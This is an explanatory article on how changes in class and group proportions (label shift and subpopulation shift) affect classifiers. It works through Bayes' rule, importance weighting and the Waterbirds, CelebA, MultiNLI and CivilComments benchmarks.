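# Subpopulation Shift and Label Shift: How Changed Group Proportions Alter What a Classifier Should Learn

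## Classifiers, populations and proportions

Subpopulation shift and label shift are two ways in which the data a classifier is used on can differ from its training data. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as X-rays into "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" or emails into "spam" and "not spam". Under label shift, the categories become more or less common. Under subpopulation shift, the proportions change among finer groups, such as older and younger patients within each diagnosis. In both cases, the inputs within each category or group look the same as before, and only the proportions change. That change alone can make a classifier that used to work well perform badly.

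Class proportions often change between training and use, partly because the people who collect training data choose them for convenience. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the example of a case-control study, in which medical researchers recruit equal numbers of people with and without a disease. Half the people in the resulting data have the disease, which is rarely true of the patients a doctor sees, and the true share is often unknown. Image collections can also have artificial proportions. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, mentions a training set with 1,000 images for each of 1,000 categories, although people don't photograph all categories equally often.

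### Bayes' rule and the place of prevalence

Call the input x, and call the thing to predict the *class*, y. For an email filter, x is the text of the message and y is "spam" or "not spam". Many classifiers output a probability for each class, which is an estimate of p(y|x): the probability that the class is y, given that the input is x. This probability is the *posterior*, because it applies after someone has looked at the input. Before anyone looks, the best available figure is the *class prevalence*, p(y), which is simply the share of each class in the population. Bayes' rule connects the two:

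p(y|x) = p(x|y) · p(y) / p(x)

The factor p(x|y) is the likelihood, or how often inputs like x turn up among members of class y. The divisor p(x) is the same for every class and only makes the probabilities add up to one. The posterior is therefore the likelihood times the prevalence, rescaled, so every prediction depends on prevalence, even if nobody included it deliberately.

A posterior is always defined for a particular population. The *training distribution*, p, is the population that supplies the labelled examples. The *deployment distribution*, q, is the population that supplies the later inputs, usually without labels. For example, a spam filter might be trained on last year's mail (p) and run on this year's (q). The usual assumption in machine learning is that p and q are the same.

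*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a case where the proportion of patients with pneumonia changes after a classifier is trained. A clinic trains the classifier in August on chest X-rays from the previous year, when 0.1% of patients had pneumonia. In January the unchanged classifier flags 5% of patients. The true rate may well be higher, because a classifier trained when pneumonia was rare should lean towards "no pneumonia" when an image is doubtful.

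A simplified version of the clinic makes the arithmetic visible. Suppose the true prevalence is 0.1% in August and 5% in January, and suppose the only useful sign on an X-ray is a certain shadow, which appears in 80% of patients with pneumonia and in 2% of the others. Out of 10,000 patients, the clinic would then expect roughly these numbers:

| Patients | August (p) | January (q) |
|---|---|---|
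| Pneumonia, shadow | 8 | 400 |
| Pneumonia, no shadow | 2 | 100 |
| No pneumonia, shadow | 200 | 190 |
| No pneumonia, no shadow | 9,790 | 9,310 |

In August, 208 patients have the shadow and 8 of them are ill, so the posterior for a patient with a shadow is about 4%. In January, 590 have it and 400 are ill, so the posterior is about 68%. The shadow and the way pneumonia produces it are the same in both months. The posterior rises because pneumonia is fifty times as common in January.

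If the classifier flags every patient with a shadow, each column of the table is a *confusion matrix*, a tally of how often each true class receives each predicted class. For a spam filter, the four entries would be spam caught, spam missed, good mail binned and good mail delivered. The rates within each class, 80% and 2%, are the same in both months, but the share of all patients flagged rises from 2.1% to 5.9%.

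Predicted probabilities are *calibrated* when they match observed frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% forecast. A classifier that outputs 4% for every shadow is calibrated in August but badly miscalibrated in January, when its predictions would average about 0.25% in a population where 5% are ill.

An *importance weight* is the deployment share of a class or group divided by its training share. If young people make up 20% of voters but only 10% of a poll's sample, a pollster who counts each young respondent twice is using a weight of two. In the clinic, the weight is 50 for pneumonia (5% over 0.1%) and about 0.95 for its absence. Multiplying the August counts by these weights gives the January counts. Reweighting can't help if a class never occurs in training, because its weight would require division by zero and there are no examples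 to reweight.

### Groups inside the classes

Members of the same class usually differ from one another, often in ways unrelated to what the classifier should predict. The lecture notes *Distribution shift* (Wong, 2022) use photographs of cats and dogs from a place where dogs are mostly outdoors and cats mostly indoors. The setting is an *attribute*, z, meaning a property of an example other than its class. A *group* is a part of the population whose internal distribution the analyst treats as fixed. Each combination of class and attribute usually forms one group, so the groups here are outdoor dogs, indoor dogs, outdoor cats and indoor cats.

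*Ordinary training*, also called empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes a model's average loss over the training examples, where the loss measures how wrong a prediction is. Each group influences this average in proportion to its size. Suppose a training set has 475 outdoor dogs, 475 indoor cats, 25 indoor dogs and 25 outdoor cats. A model that uses only the background, labelling every outdoor animal a dog and every indoor animal a cat, is right on 950 of the 1,000 photographs. But it gets every indoor dog and every outdoor cat wrong, so its *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where it does worst, is zero.

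The dependence between background and animal in this training set is a *spurious correlation*, meaning that it holds in training but need not hold in deployment. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) describes another in a standard language task, where a model must decide whether one sentence contradicts another. Words like "never" are correlated with contradiction in the training data because of the writing habits of the crowdworkers who produced the sentences. A model that relies on such words will do well on average but badly on contradictions that contain none of them.

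Bayes' rule has room for this as well. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, treat an input as a set of core features, which really do indicate the class, together with attributes. They then split the posterior into three factors:

p(y|x) = [p(core|y) / p(core)] · [p(z|y, core) / p(z|core)] · p(y)

The last factor is class prevalence, as before, and the middle one is the attribute's contribution. For example, a blurred animal photographed outdoors might look equally like a dog or a cat. In the training set above, 95% of dogs are outdoors, against 50% of all animals, so the middle factor for "dog" is 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9, and the background raises the probability of "dog" from 50% to 95%. In a town where half of the dogs and half of the cats are outdoors, the factor is 1 and the probability stays at 50%. Dogs are as common in the town as in the training set, so the difference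 comes only from the mix of settings within each class.

### Why something has to stay fixed

No method can cope with every possible change if all it has is labelled training data and unlabelled inputs from deployment. Dive into Deep Learning gives an example in which the photographs stay the same, but from tomorrow everything called a cat is a dog and everything called a dog is a cat. No method can detect this swap from the unlabelled photographs, and a classifier that was perfect before it would be wrong every time afterwards.

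Beyond this example too, meaningful prediction of the deployment labels is not feasible without assumptions about the shift, and *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited* (Tasche, 2026) still starts from this point. Every named shift is therefore an assumption about what stays fixed. The joint distribution of inputs x and classes y factors as p(y) · p(x|y) or as p(x) · p(y|x), and each classical assumption keeps one factor fixed while the other changes.

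Covariate shift is the assumption that the distribution of inputs changes while p(y|x) stays fixed, so a given input has the same chance of belonging to each class as before. Dive into Deep Learning illustrates it with a cat-and-dog classifier trained on photographs and later given cartoons.

Label shift instead assumes that p(x|y) stays fixed while p(y) changes. More patients have pneumonia in winter, but pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray in January as in August. Someone who assumed covariate shift in the simplified clinic would keep reporting a 4% chance of pneumonia for every shadow in January, when the correct figure is 68%. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a cough, which is weak evidence of pneumonia in normal times and much stronger evidence during an epidemic.

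In subpopulation shift, the groups stay the same but their proportions change. For example, a classifier might be trained on data from a hospital with mostly working-age patients, then used at one where most patients are over seventy. The working assumption is that an X-ray of a seventy-five-year-old with pneumonia looks the same at both hospitals, and likewise for the other groups. For subpopulation shift, *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of test datasets, requires that every group in deployment also occur in training, though its proportion may differ. If a new hospital's equipment produces images unlike any in the training data, the problem is instead what the paper calls domain generalization. Its tumour dataset is an example, with training slides from some hospitals and test slides from a different one. Deciding whether a new hospital is a case of subpopulation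 shift therefore requires knowing how its patients and images differ from those in the training data.

An assumption can also be too weak to guarantee successful learning. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, considered three conditions: covariate shift, similarity between the two input distributions, and the existence of a classifier, among those under consideration, with low error on both populations. They proved that covariate shift combined with only one of the other two is not enough. They also constructed pairs of tasks that look identical from the data available to the learner, where reweighting the training examples to match the new inputs greatly helps in one task and does serious damage in the other. These results concern covariate shift and do not carry over directly to label shift, but they are a good reason to check exactly what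 any correction method assumes.

### Two lines of work

Research on changed class prevalence is the older of the two traditions. Lipton and colleagues trace precursors of their method to epidemiology in 1966, and note that econometricians in the 1970s dealt with a similar problem in samples that over-represented people who had made certain choices. In machine learning, a standard reference is the 2002 paper by Saerens and colleagues. They corrected a trained classifier's output probabilities for the new prevalence without retraining it, and estimated that prevalence from unlabelled data where necessary.

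Amos Storkey's opening chapter for Quiñonero-Candela's collection *Dataset shift in machine learning* (2009) set out how training and test data can differ, and called label shift "prior probability shift". Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues gave a causal account in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012). They assumed that the mechanism by which a cause produces its effect carries no information about how common the cause is, so one can change without the other. If the input causes the class, a change in the distribution of inputs leaves p(y|x) the same, and covariate shift is the natural description. If the class causes the input, p(x|y) stays stable instead. Their example of the second case is handwriting. A person intends to write a 7, and the intention produces the image, so a classifier that reads digits infers a cause from its effect. Diagnosis works the same way, since diseases cause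 symptoms. Schölkopf later recalled, in *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019), that many classifiers in practice seemed to infer causes from effects.

The causal account is helpful, but it covers only a simple case with one cause, one effect and no hidden common influences. Being a dog may cause the ears in a photograph, but it does not cause the lawn in quite the same way. The link between dogs and lawns can change from one town to the next even when the dogs themselves do not.

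Failures of this latter kind led to research on group robustness, which took its present form around 2019. Sagawa and colleagues trained a network that told waterbirds from landbirds with 97.3% accuracy on average, but with 60.0% accuracy on its worst group. Researchers working on prior correction mostly try to estimate the new proportions and adjust for them, whereas those working on group robustness more often assume the new proportions are unknown and aim for a model that does tolerably well on every group, whatever the mix. The two lines of research have overlapped only occasionally. One example is *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier*, which keeps the methods of prior correction but divides each class into unknown subclasses whose proportions can change.

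The vocabulary is inconsistent, partly because of this split history. Label shift is also called "target shift" and "prior probability shift", and most papers say "source" and "target" for training and deployment. Dive into Deep Learning swaps the letters in its section on corrections, using q for training and p for deployment. Wong classifies subpopulation shift as covariate shift but illustrates it with a population that goes from half dogs and half cats to 90% dogs and 10% cats, which is a change in class prevalence.

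## How the two shifts are defined and when they coincide

A little notation clears up most of this confusion. Suppose a population consists of several groups, and let P_g(x, y) be the distribution of inputs and classes inside group g. The training distribution mixes the groups in proportions p(g), and the deployment distribution mixes the same groups in proportions q(g):

p(x, y) = Σ_g p(g) · P_g(x, y)

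q(x, y) = Σ_g q(g) · P_g(x, y)

The symbol Σ_g means a sum over all groups. In subpopulation shift, the distributions P_g are the same in both lines and only their weights differ. Sagawa and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both start from such mixtures. Yang and colleagues also use the term for attributes that never occur in training. A group with such an attribute has p(g) = 0, so reweighting can't help.

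The definition of subpopulation shift requires a choice of groups, and when the groups are the classes, it becomes label shift. Every member of the group "pneumonia" then has the class pneumonia, so P_g reduces to the distribution of X-rays among pneumonia patients, and the weights are the class prevalences. Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2022) define label shift this way in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, with a common class as the majority group and a rare class as the minority group.

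Subpopulation shift can also be treated as label shift. If each combination of class and attribute is a group, then subpopulation shift keeps p(x|y, z) fixed while p(y, z) changes. Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Beyond Invariance* that this is label shift with the pair (y, z) as the label. A model that had to predict both the animal and the setting would therefore face only label shift. The two problems differ only because a classifier usually has to predict the animal alone, which merges several groups into one class.

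### What happens when groups merge into a class

Take one class y and split it by attribute. The distribution of inputs in the class is an average over its groups:

p(x|y) = Σ_z p(z|y) · p(x|y, z)

q(x|y) = Σ_z q(z|y) · p(x|y, z)

The second line has p(x|y, z) in place of q(x|y, z) because we assume that each group keeps its own distribution. If q(z|y) = p(z|y) in every class, the two lines are identical and label shift holds. If the attribute mix within a class changes, p(x|y) generally changes too, and label shift fails.

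The word "generally" covers a few exceptions. For an attribute with two values, 0 and 1, subtracting the first line from the second gives

q(x|y) − p(x|y) = [q(z=1|y) − p(z=1|y)] · [p(x|y, z=1) − p(x|y, z=0)]

The product is zero for every input only if the mix inside the class has not changed or the inputs of that class have the same distribution whatever the attribute's value. For example, a hospital might start to see more pneumonia patients with long surnames, but their X-rays would look the same as those of other pneumonia patients. With three or more attribute values, several changes could also cancel out, though it would be unwise to count on this.

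The condition is hard to meet because z can be anything visible in the input, recorded or not. In the clinic example, label shift requires January's pneumonia patients to resemble August's in age, severity, build and everything else visible on an X-ray. If pneumonia patients are older in winter, the assumption is somewhat wrong.

The label shift assumption can fail for a coarse label even when it holds for a finer one. Suppose a classifier detects pneumonia without distinguishing bacterial from viral cases, which tend to look different on X-rays. An outbreak of viral pneumonia changes how common each type is but not how each type looks, so it is label shift for the detailed diagnosis. But the typical X-ray among all pneumonia patients changes, so the assumption fails for the single label "pneumonia". *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift* (2026) makes the same point about responses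 that an analyst sorts into a target set and everything else. The mix of responses outside the target set can change, which changes the distribution of inputs in that group.

It helps to separate the change in prevalence from the change inside the classes. The importance weight of a group is a product of the two:

q(y, z) / p(y, z) = [q(y) / p(y)] · [q(z|y) / p(z|y)]

As an example, the table compares the training set of dogs and cats from the previous section with three possible deployment populations of 1,000 photographs. The column "Background rule" gives the accuracy of the model that uses only the background. The last column gives the correct probability of "dog" for a blurred outdoor animal whose shape fits both species equally well.

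| Population | Outdoor dogs | Indoor dogs | Outdoor cats | Indoor cats | Background rule | Blurred outdoor animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 475 | 25 | 25 | 475 | 95% | 95% |
| Only p(y) changes | 760 | 40 | 10 | 190 | 95% | 99% |
| Only p(z\|y) changes | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 50% | 50% |
| Both change | 400 | 400 | 100 | 100 | 50% | 80% |

In label shift, only p(y) changes. Here, both groups of dogs have a weight of 1.6 and both groups of cats have a weight of 0.4. The background rule does as well as before, because 95% of each class still has its usual background.

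When only p(z|y) changes, the class weights are exactly 1, so correcting for class prevalence would not change any prediction. But the group weights are about 0.53 for the two common groups and 10 for the two rare ones, and the background rule does no better than chance. When p(y) also changes, class weights capture only part of the shift. Dogs are more common in the last population, and this accounts for all of the 80% in its last column, because the background is no longer informative.

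The overall share of outdoor photographs doesn't show whether label shift holds. That share rises from 50% to 77% in the population where label shift holds and stays at 50% in both populations where it fails. Label shift depends on whether the attribute mix within each class stays the same, and the overall share of an attribute can change merely because the class proportions change.

### Groups defined by an attribute alone

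Researchers often define groups without reference to the class. For example, the groups might be age bands when a hospital treats older patients than the training hospital did. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, distinguish two kinds of shift in such groups. In *demographic shift*, the group shares change, but everything within each group stays the same, including how common the disease is. In *group-conditional prior probability shift*, the prevalence of the disease changes by different amounts in different groups, while p(x|y, z) stays fixed. Both shifts can happen at once. With only one group, group-conditional prior probability shift is ordinary label shift.

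Label shift reweights each example by a factor that depends only on its class, while demographic shift uses a factor that depends only on its attribute. Demographic shift usually changes class prevalence too, because old people fall ill more often, so it is easy to mistake for label shift. In an invented example to show the difference, 2,000 of 10,000 patients at the training hospital are 70 or older, compared with 8,000 at the new hospital.

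| Hospital and age | Ill, shadow | Ill, no shadow | Healthy, shadow | Healthy, no shadow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, under 70 | 320 | 80 | 152 | 7,448 |
| Training, 70 and over | 240 | 160 | 160 | 1,440 |
| New, under 70 | 80 | 20 | 38 | 1,862 |
| New, 70 and over | 960 | 640 | 640 | 5,760 |

Within each age band, the proportions are the same at both hospitals. Across all patients, prevalence rises from 8% to 17%. The share of ill patients with a shadow falls from 70% to 61%, so p(x|y) has changed and this is not label shift. The probability of illness given a shadow falls from 64% to 61%, so p(y|x) has also changed and this is not covariate shift either. A shadow is slightly weaker evidence of the disease at the new hospital, even though the disease is twice as common there, because healthy old people in this example often have shadows. A label-shift correction would wrongly have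 raised the probability of illness given a shadow to 81%.

*Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* (Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues, 2022) describes this in causal terms. If group membership affects only the inputs, and the inputs then determine the class, a new group mix produces covariate shift. If group membership affects only the class, and the class then produces the inputs, a new mix produces label shift. If it affects both directly, neither assumption applies. Medical data often mixes the two causal directions. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (Cheng, Maity and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that may use both age and symptoms as inputs, although the disease doesn't cause the patient's age and the symptoms don't cause the disease.

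### When subpopulation shift is covariate shift

Wong's lecture notes file subpopulation shift under covariate shift. Part of the explanation is vocabulary. "Covariate shift" has not always had its present narrow meaning, and Storkey and Sugiyama, in *Mixture Regression for Covariate Shift*, used it for any difference between the training and test distributions. But the filing is sometimes right in the narrow sense as well. For groups defined by an attribute alone, the new posterior is

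q(y|x) = Σ_z p(y|x, z) · q(z|x)

This equals the old posterior whenever the change in q(z|x) makes no difference, and there are two simple ways for that to happen.

In one case, the groups contain different kinds of input, but a given input has the same label probabilities, p(y|x), in every group. Chatterji and colleagues call this *group-covariate shift*.

The other is that the input reveals the group. If the hospital's classifier receives the patient's age along with the X-ray, then a shadow means a 68% chance of illness for someone under 70 and a 60% chance for someone older, at both hospitals. Covariate shift now holds exactly, though it failed when the classifier had only the X-ray. So whether a shift counts as covariate shift can depend on what the input includes.

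In a further case, a photograph always determines which animal it shows, so p(y|x) is 0 or 1 in every population, and changing the mix of groups cannot alter it. Every subpopulation shift is then a covariate shift, however the groups are defined. Wong probably had this case in mind, since the notes include the remark that a cat remains a cat indoors or outdoors. In this case, Wong's change from half dogs to 90% dogs is both a covariate shift and a label shift, provided that dogs and cats look the same as before.

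The classification fails when inputs are ambiguous and the link between class and attribute changes. For the blurred outdoor animal, p(y|x) changes once both species spend half their time outdoors, even though the photograph shows the background z perfectly. The photograph doesn't determine the species y, so it doesn't determine the group, which is a combination of y and z.

### The Waterbirds example

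The most familiar dataset in research on group robustness, Waterbirds, is almost a pure case of a changed attribute mix within classes. Sagawa and colleagues made it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In training, they put 95% of waterbirds on water and 95% of landbirds on land. In the test set, they split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds. *ExMap* (2024) lists the counts for all four groups:

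| Group | Training | Test | Importance weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 (73.0%) | 2,255 (38.9%) | 0.53 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 (3.8%) | 2,255 (38.9%) | 10.1 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 (1.2%) | 642 (11.1%) | 9.5 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 (22.0%) | 642 (11.1%) | 0.50 |
| Total | 4,795 | 5,794 | |

The share of waterbirds falls only slightly, from 23.2% to 22.2%. The class weights are 0.95 for waterbirds and 1.01 for landbirds. Anyone who compared only the class proportions would conclude the two sets were nearly the same.

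To see what this does to a single prediction, suppose a model trained on this data assigns an image the posteriors 0.70, 0.02, 0.24 and 0.04 over the four groups, in the order of the table. The probability of a waterbird is 0.24 + 0.04 = 0.28, so the model answers "landbird". Bayes' rule gives the adjustment for a new mix. The likelihood p(x|y, z) is proportional to the training posterior divided by the training share, and it is the same in both populations, so multiplying by the new share gives the new posterior up to a constant:

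q(y, z|x) ∝ p(y, z|x) · q(y, z) / p(y, z)

Multiplying the four posteriors by their weights gives 0.37, 0.20, 2.28 and 0.02. Dividing by their total, 2.87, gives 0.13, 0.07, 0.79 and 0.01. The probability of a waterbird is now 0.80, so the prediction changes to waterbird. With class weights instead of group weights, this probability would have been 0.27, almost the same as before reweighting.

The odds explain the size of this change. The image almost certainly has a land background. Among training images on land, landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 62 to 1, yet the model's odds for landbird are only about 3 to 1, so the bird's appearance must favor waterbird by a factor of about 21. In the test set, landbirds outnumber waterbirds on land by only 3.5 to 1. The factor of 21 easily outweighs this, which makes waterbird the more likely label.

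Cheng and colleagues describe the shifts by how they change the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the two classes' probabilities. Covariate shift leaves the log-odds of every input unchanged, label shift changes them by the same amount for every input, and a more general change of groups changes them by an amount that depends on the attribute. In Waterbirds, the odds of "waterbird" rise by a factor of about 18 for an image that clearly shows land and fall by a factor of about 20 for one that clearly shows water. If only class prevalence had changed, by the observed amount, the odds would have fallen by 6% for every image.

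*Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift* shows that label shift between two classes never changes how the correct probabilities rank the inputs. If one patient was more likely to be ill than another before the shift, that patient still is afterwards, so moving the threshold for a positive answer is enough. In Waterbirds, the order can reverse. An image on clear land goes from a 28% chance of being a waterbird to 87%, while an image on clear water goes from 90% to 31%, so no single threshold on the old probabilities can give the right answer for both.

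The calculation assumes that the new proportions are known and that the model's probabilities are correct. In practice, either assumption may be wrong, and estimating unknown proportions is a separate problem.

### Two ways proportions matter

The 0.28 in the Waterbirds calculation could mean that the photograph is ambiguous, so that even an expert would have to consider where such birds usually live. It could also mean that the model has seen only 56 waterbirds on land and hasn't learned to recognize them well. The proportions of the training groups matter in both cases, but for different reasons.

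When inputs are ambiguous, changing the group proportions changes the best possible rule, no matter how much data is available. Sun and colleagues therefore argue that "spurious" correlations can be worth using. For example, if a disease is more common in one demographic group in the current population, a patient's group is real evidence about an ambiguous X-ray. It is misleading only if the correlation comes from a different population.

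*Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (Pan, Wang et al., 2026) provides a model where the effect can be calculated. Each example has two attributes, one that always matches the class and one that matches it only some of the time. The classifier receives only a noisy measurement of each, drawn from a bell curve around the true value. The measurement of the reliable attribute therefore leaves some doubt about the class, which the second attribute can help reduce.

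In the paper's main setting, both measurements are equally informative about their own attributes. If the two classes are also equally common, a linear classifier that ignores the second measurement is right 92% of the time in every group. But if the second attribute matches the class in 95% of training examples, the formulas imply that the best linear classifier for the training mix relies heavily on the second measurement. Its accuracy is about 97% where the attribute matches the class and 71% where it doesn't. That gives 96% on the training mix, which is better than 92%, but 84% on a population with equal groups. More training data would not change this classifier, because it is already the best linear one for the training mix. If the reliable attribute could be measured without noise, the second measurement would be useless and the best rule would be the same for every mix.

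When the input determines the class, as it does for dogs and cats, the best rule is the same whatever the group proportions. The proportions affect only which rule a model learns from finite data, since many rules usually fit the training set and some are easier to learn than others. Chatterji and colleagues illustrate this with two classes of points that a straight line can separate without error. The line that leaves the widest gap between the classes fits every training point, but it tilts away from the true boundary when some groups have many more points than others. Removing the surplus points from the large groups and repeating the procedure gives a line closer to the true boundary.

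Something similar seems to happen in Waterbirds. The network that Sagawa and colleagues trained in the ordinary way classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. Its worst-group accuracy was low only on new images. People can usually tell the birds apart without looking at the background, so ambiguous photographs probably don't explain the errors. The network fit the rare training examples in a way that didn't generalize to similar images.

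Small groups limit learning even when inputs are ambiguous. Chatterji and colleagues study the *excess risk*, meaning how much more often a trained classifier errs than the best possible classifier for the deployment population, here one with equal groups. They prove that under label shift, no learning algorithm can guarantee an excess risk below

1 / (600 · n_min^(1/3))

where n_min is the number of training examples in the smaller class. The result assumes one-dimensional inputs whose distributions vary smoothly, and the constant is too small for the number itself to mean much. What is interesting is how it scales. Halving the bound takes eight times as many examples of the rare class, and examples of the common class don't enter into it at all. To label an input correctly, one has to know which class produces such inputs more often, and perfect knowledge of the common class still leaves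 the rare one unknown.

Under group-covariate shift, by contrast, the groups share one p(y|x), so examples from the large group help wherever its inputs overlap with the small group's. When there is little overlap, the same kind of bound applies again. So whether extra majority data helps depends on which distribution the groups share.

### How much average performance can change

Once a classifier is trained and fixed, changing the mix of groups does not change its error rate within any group, because each group keeps its internal distribution. Asiaee and Aryan use this to show which fairness criteria still hold after a disease's prevalence shifts within demographic groups. A classifier whose error rates among the ill and among the healthy are equal across demographic groups will keep them equal, but one that flags the same share of each demographic group will usually stop doing so when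 the disease becomes more common in one of them.

Average performance, too, can change only because the weights on the groups change. Let R_g be the classifier's *risk* in group g, which is its average loss there, or simply its error rate. Then

R_q − R_p = Σ_g [q(g) − p(g)] · R_g

From this, Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, derive a bound:

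|R_q − R_p| ≤ d(p, q) · (R_max − R_min)

Here R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest group risks, and d(p, q) is the *total variation distance* between the two mixes. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences |q(g) − p(g)|, which equals the share of the population that would have to switch groups to turn one mix into the other.

The proof compares the groups that gain share with those that lose it. The total share gained equals the total lost, and both equal d(p, q). The change in risk is d(p, q) multiplied by the difference between the gaining groups' average risk and the losing groups' average risk. That difference can't exceed the gap between the highest and lowest group risks. It can be negative, in which case risk is lower on the new population. With only two groups, the size of the change equals the bound, and only its sign can vary.

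In Waterbirds, the distance between the training and test mixes is 0.45. Ordinary training has a reported average accuracy of 97.3%, weighted by the groups' training shares. The worst group has an error rate of 40%, so error rates differ between groups by at most 40 percentage points. The bound therefore limits the fall in average accuracy to 0.45 × 40 = 18 points, which means accuracy on the evenly split test set must be at least 79%.

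The bound holds only if the distribution within each group stays the same, so the two classes can't serve as the groups here. The distance between the class proportions is only 0.01, which would limit the change in accuracy to about one point, but the actual drop is at least 1.7 points. Even the smallest test groups make up 11% of the test set, so a 40% error rate in any one group lowers accuracy by at least 4.4 points, to 95.6% at most.

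If every group had the same risk, changing the group proportions would not change the average risk. Ordinary training tends to make the group risks differ, and more so when the training proportions are skewed. Kim and colleagues prove a version of this for two groups, one in which a binary attribute always agrees with the class and one in which it always disagrees, with the two classes equally common in both. If the model minimizes the average loss exactly, the disagreeing group's risk minus the agreeing group's risk never decreases as the agreeing group's share of the training data rises from one half towards one. The difference can stay the same, for instance, when the inputs determine the class and the model can represent the perfect rule.

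A skewed training mix can therefore do harm in two ways: it can be far from the deployment mix, and it can widen the spread of risks, which is multiplied by that distance. Kim and colleagues simulated four groups, with two majority groups together making up 90% of the training data, and tested on groups of equal size. TabPFN, a model pretrained to make predictions from tables of data, averaged about 66% accuracy across the four groups and about 31% in the worst one.

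## Which proportions change in the image and text benchmarks

Waterbirds is unusual among the standard benchmarks because Sagawa and colleagues deliberately gave its test set a different group mix from its training set. They could do this because they produced the images themselves. CelebA and MultiNLI consist of real photographs and sentences, so the researchers could not generate more examples of the rare groups and kept the proportions they found. As a result, these two datasets, which are among the best-known benchmarks for subpopulation shift, contain hardly any shift between training and test.

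### CelebA: a small shift and a very small group

CelebA is a collection of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities, with labels for attributes such as blond hair, eyeglasses and sex. In the version used for research on group robustness, the class is hair colour (blond or not blond) and the attribute is sex. *ExMap* lists the counts:

| Group | Training | Test | Importance weight |
|---|---|---|---|
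| Women, not blond | 71,629 (44.0%) | 9,767 (48.9%) | 1.11 |
| Men, not blond | 66,874 (41.1%) | 7,535 (37.7%) | 0.92 |
| Blond women | 22,880 (14.1%) | 2,480 (12.4%) | 0.88 |
| Blond men | 1,387 (0.9%) | 180 (0.9%) | 1.06 |
| Total | 162,770 | 19,962 | |

Both p(y) and p(z|y) change slightly in CelebA. From the training set to the test set, the share of blond people falls from 14.9% to 13.3%, and the share of men among them rises from 5.7% to 6.8%. All four group weights are close to 1, and the total variation distance between the training and test proportions is 0.05, compared with 0.45 in Waterbirds. *ExMap* suggests that the official split was probably random. That can't be quite right for individual photographs, because a random test set of this size would rarely differ from the training set's 44.0% share of non-blond women by more than one point, and the actual test set differs by five.

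A shift this small does almost nothing to average accuracy. Sun and colleagues report a model from ordinary training that is right on 96.5%, 99.6%, 86.5% and 40.3% of the four groups, in the order of the table. Weighting those figures by different mixes gives:

| Population | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Training mix | 95.9% |
| Official test mix | 95.9% |
| Four equal groups | 80.7% |
| Blond men only | 40.3% |

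The model is bad at recognizing blond men, but labelling all of them correctly would raise its average accuracy on the test set by only half a percentage point.

Researchers report worst-group accuracy on CelebA because it is a lower bound on average accuracy for every possible mix of groups, including very implausible ones. Average accuracy falls to that bound only in a population made up entirely of the worst group. Worst-group accuracy does not measure the effect of any shift between CelebA's training and test sets. It is also rather noisy here because it depends on 180 photographs, and sampling error alone is about seven points in either direction.

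### MultiNLI: no shift by construction

Each MultiNLI example is a pair of sentences, and the classifier must decide whether the second follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The attribute is whether the second sentence contains a negation word ("nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing"), so there are six groups. The smallest, entailments with a negation word, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples, or 0.7%.

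The original split put about 90% of the examples in the training set and kept the test labels behind an online leaderboard, so researchers could not calculate test accuracy by group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore pooled the examples with public labels, shuffled them, and assigned 50% to training, 20% to validation and 30% to testing. Any difference in group proportions between the new training and test sets is due to chance.

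Sun and colleagues give the largest group's share as 49% in both sets, but Yang and colleagues count 67,376 training examples in the largest group, or 33%. Whichever figure is right, a random split keeps the share the same in both sets.

The attribute is also cruder than its usual name, "negation", implies. A sentence with "not" or "didn't" counts as having no negation word.

### CivilComments and its overlapping groups

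CivilComments contains comments on online news articles from a commenting platform that closed in 2017. The class is whether a comment is toxic. According to *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023), about ten people rated each comment, though some had more than a hundred raters. About 8% of the roughly two million comments count as toxic, but this share varies with the identities mentioned.

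Koh and colleagues made the version that most later work uses. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) reports that it has 447,998 comments. The training and test comments come from different articles. Each comment has eight attributes, one for each identity it may mention: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White.

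A comment can mention several of the eight identities, so the groups overlap. Their shares therefore don't add up to one, and the formula for a mixture of groups doesn't apply directly. Avoiding overlap would require 512 groups, one for each combination of the eight mentions and two classes, and many would presumably be almost empty. Koh and colleagues instead calculate accuracy separately on the toxic and non-toxic comments that mention each identity, and report the lowest of the 16 figures.

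*Just Train Twice* (2021), which proposes a training method for rare groups, lists all 16 figures for a model trained in the ordinary way. The model recognized 57% of the toxic comments that mention Christians and 75% of those that mention Black people. But it also wrongly flagged 25% of the harmless comments that mention Black people, against 4% of those that mention Christians. One would expect this pattern from a model that raises its probability of toxicity whenever a comment mentions Black people, since it would catch more of the toxic comments in that group and wrongly flag more of the harmless ones.

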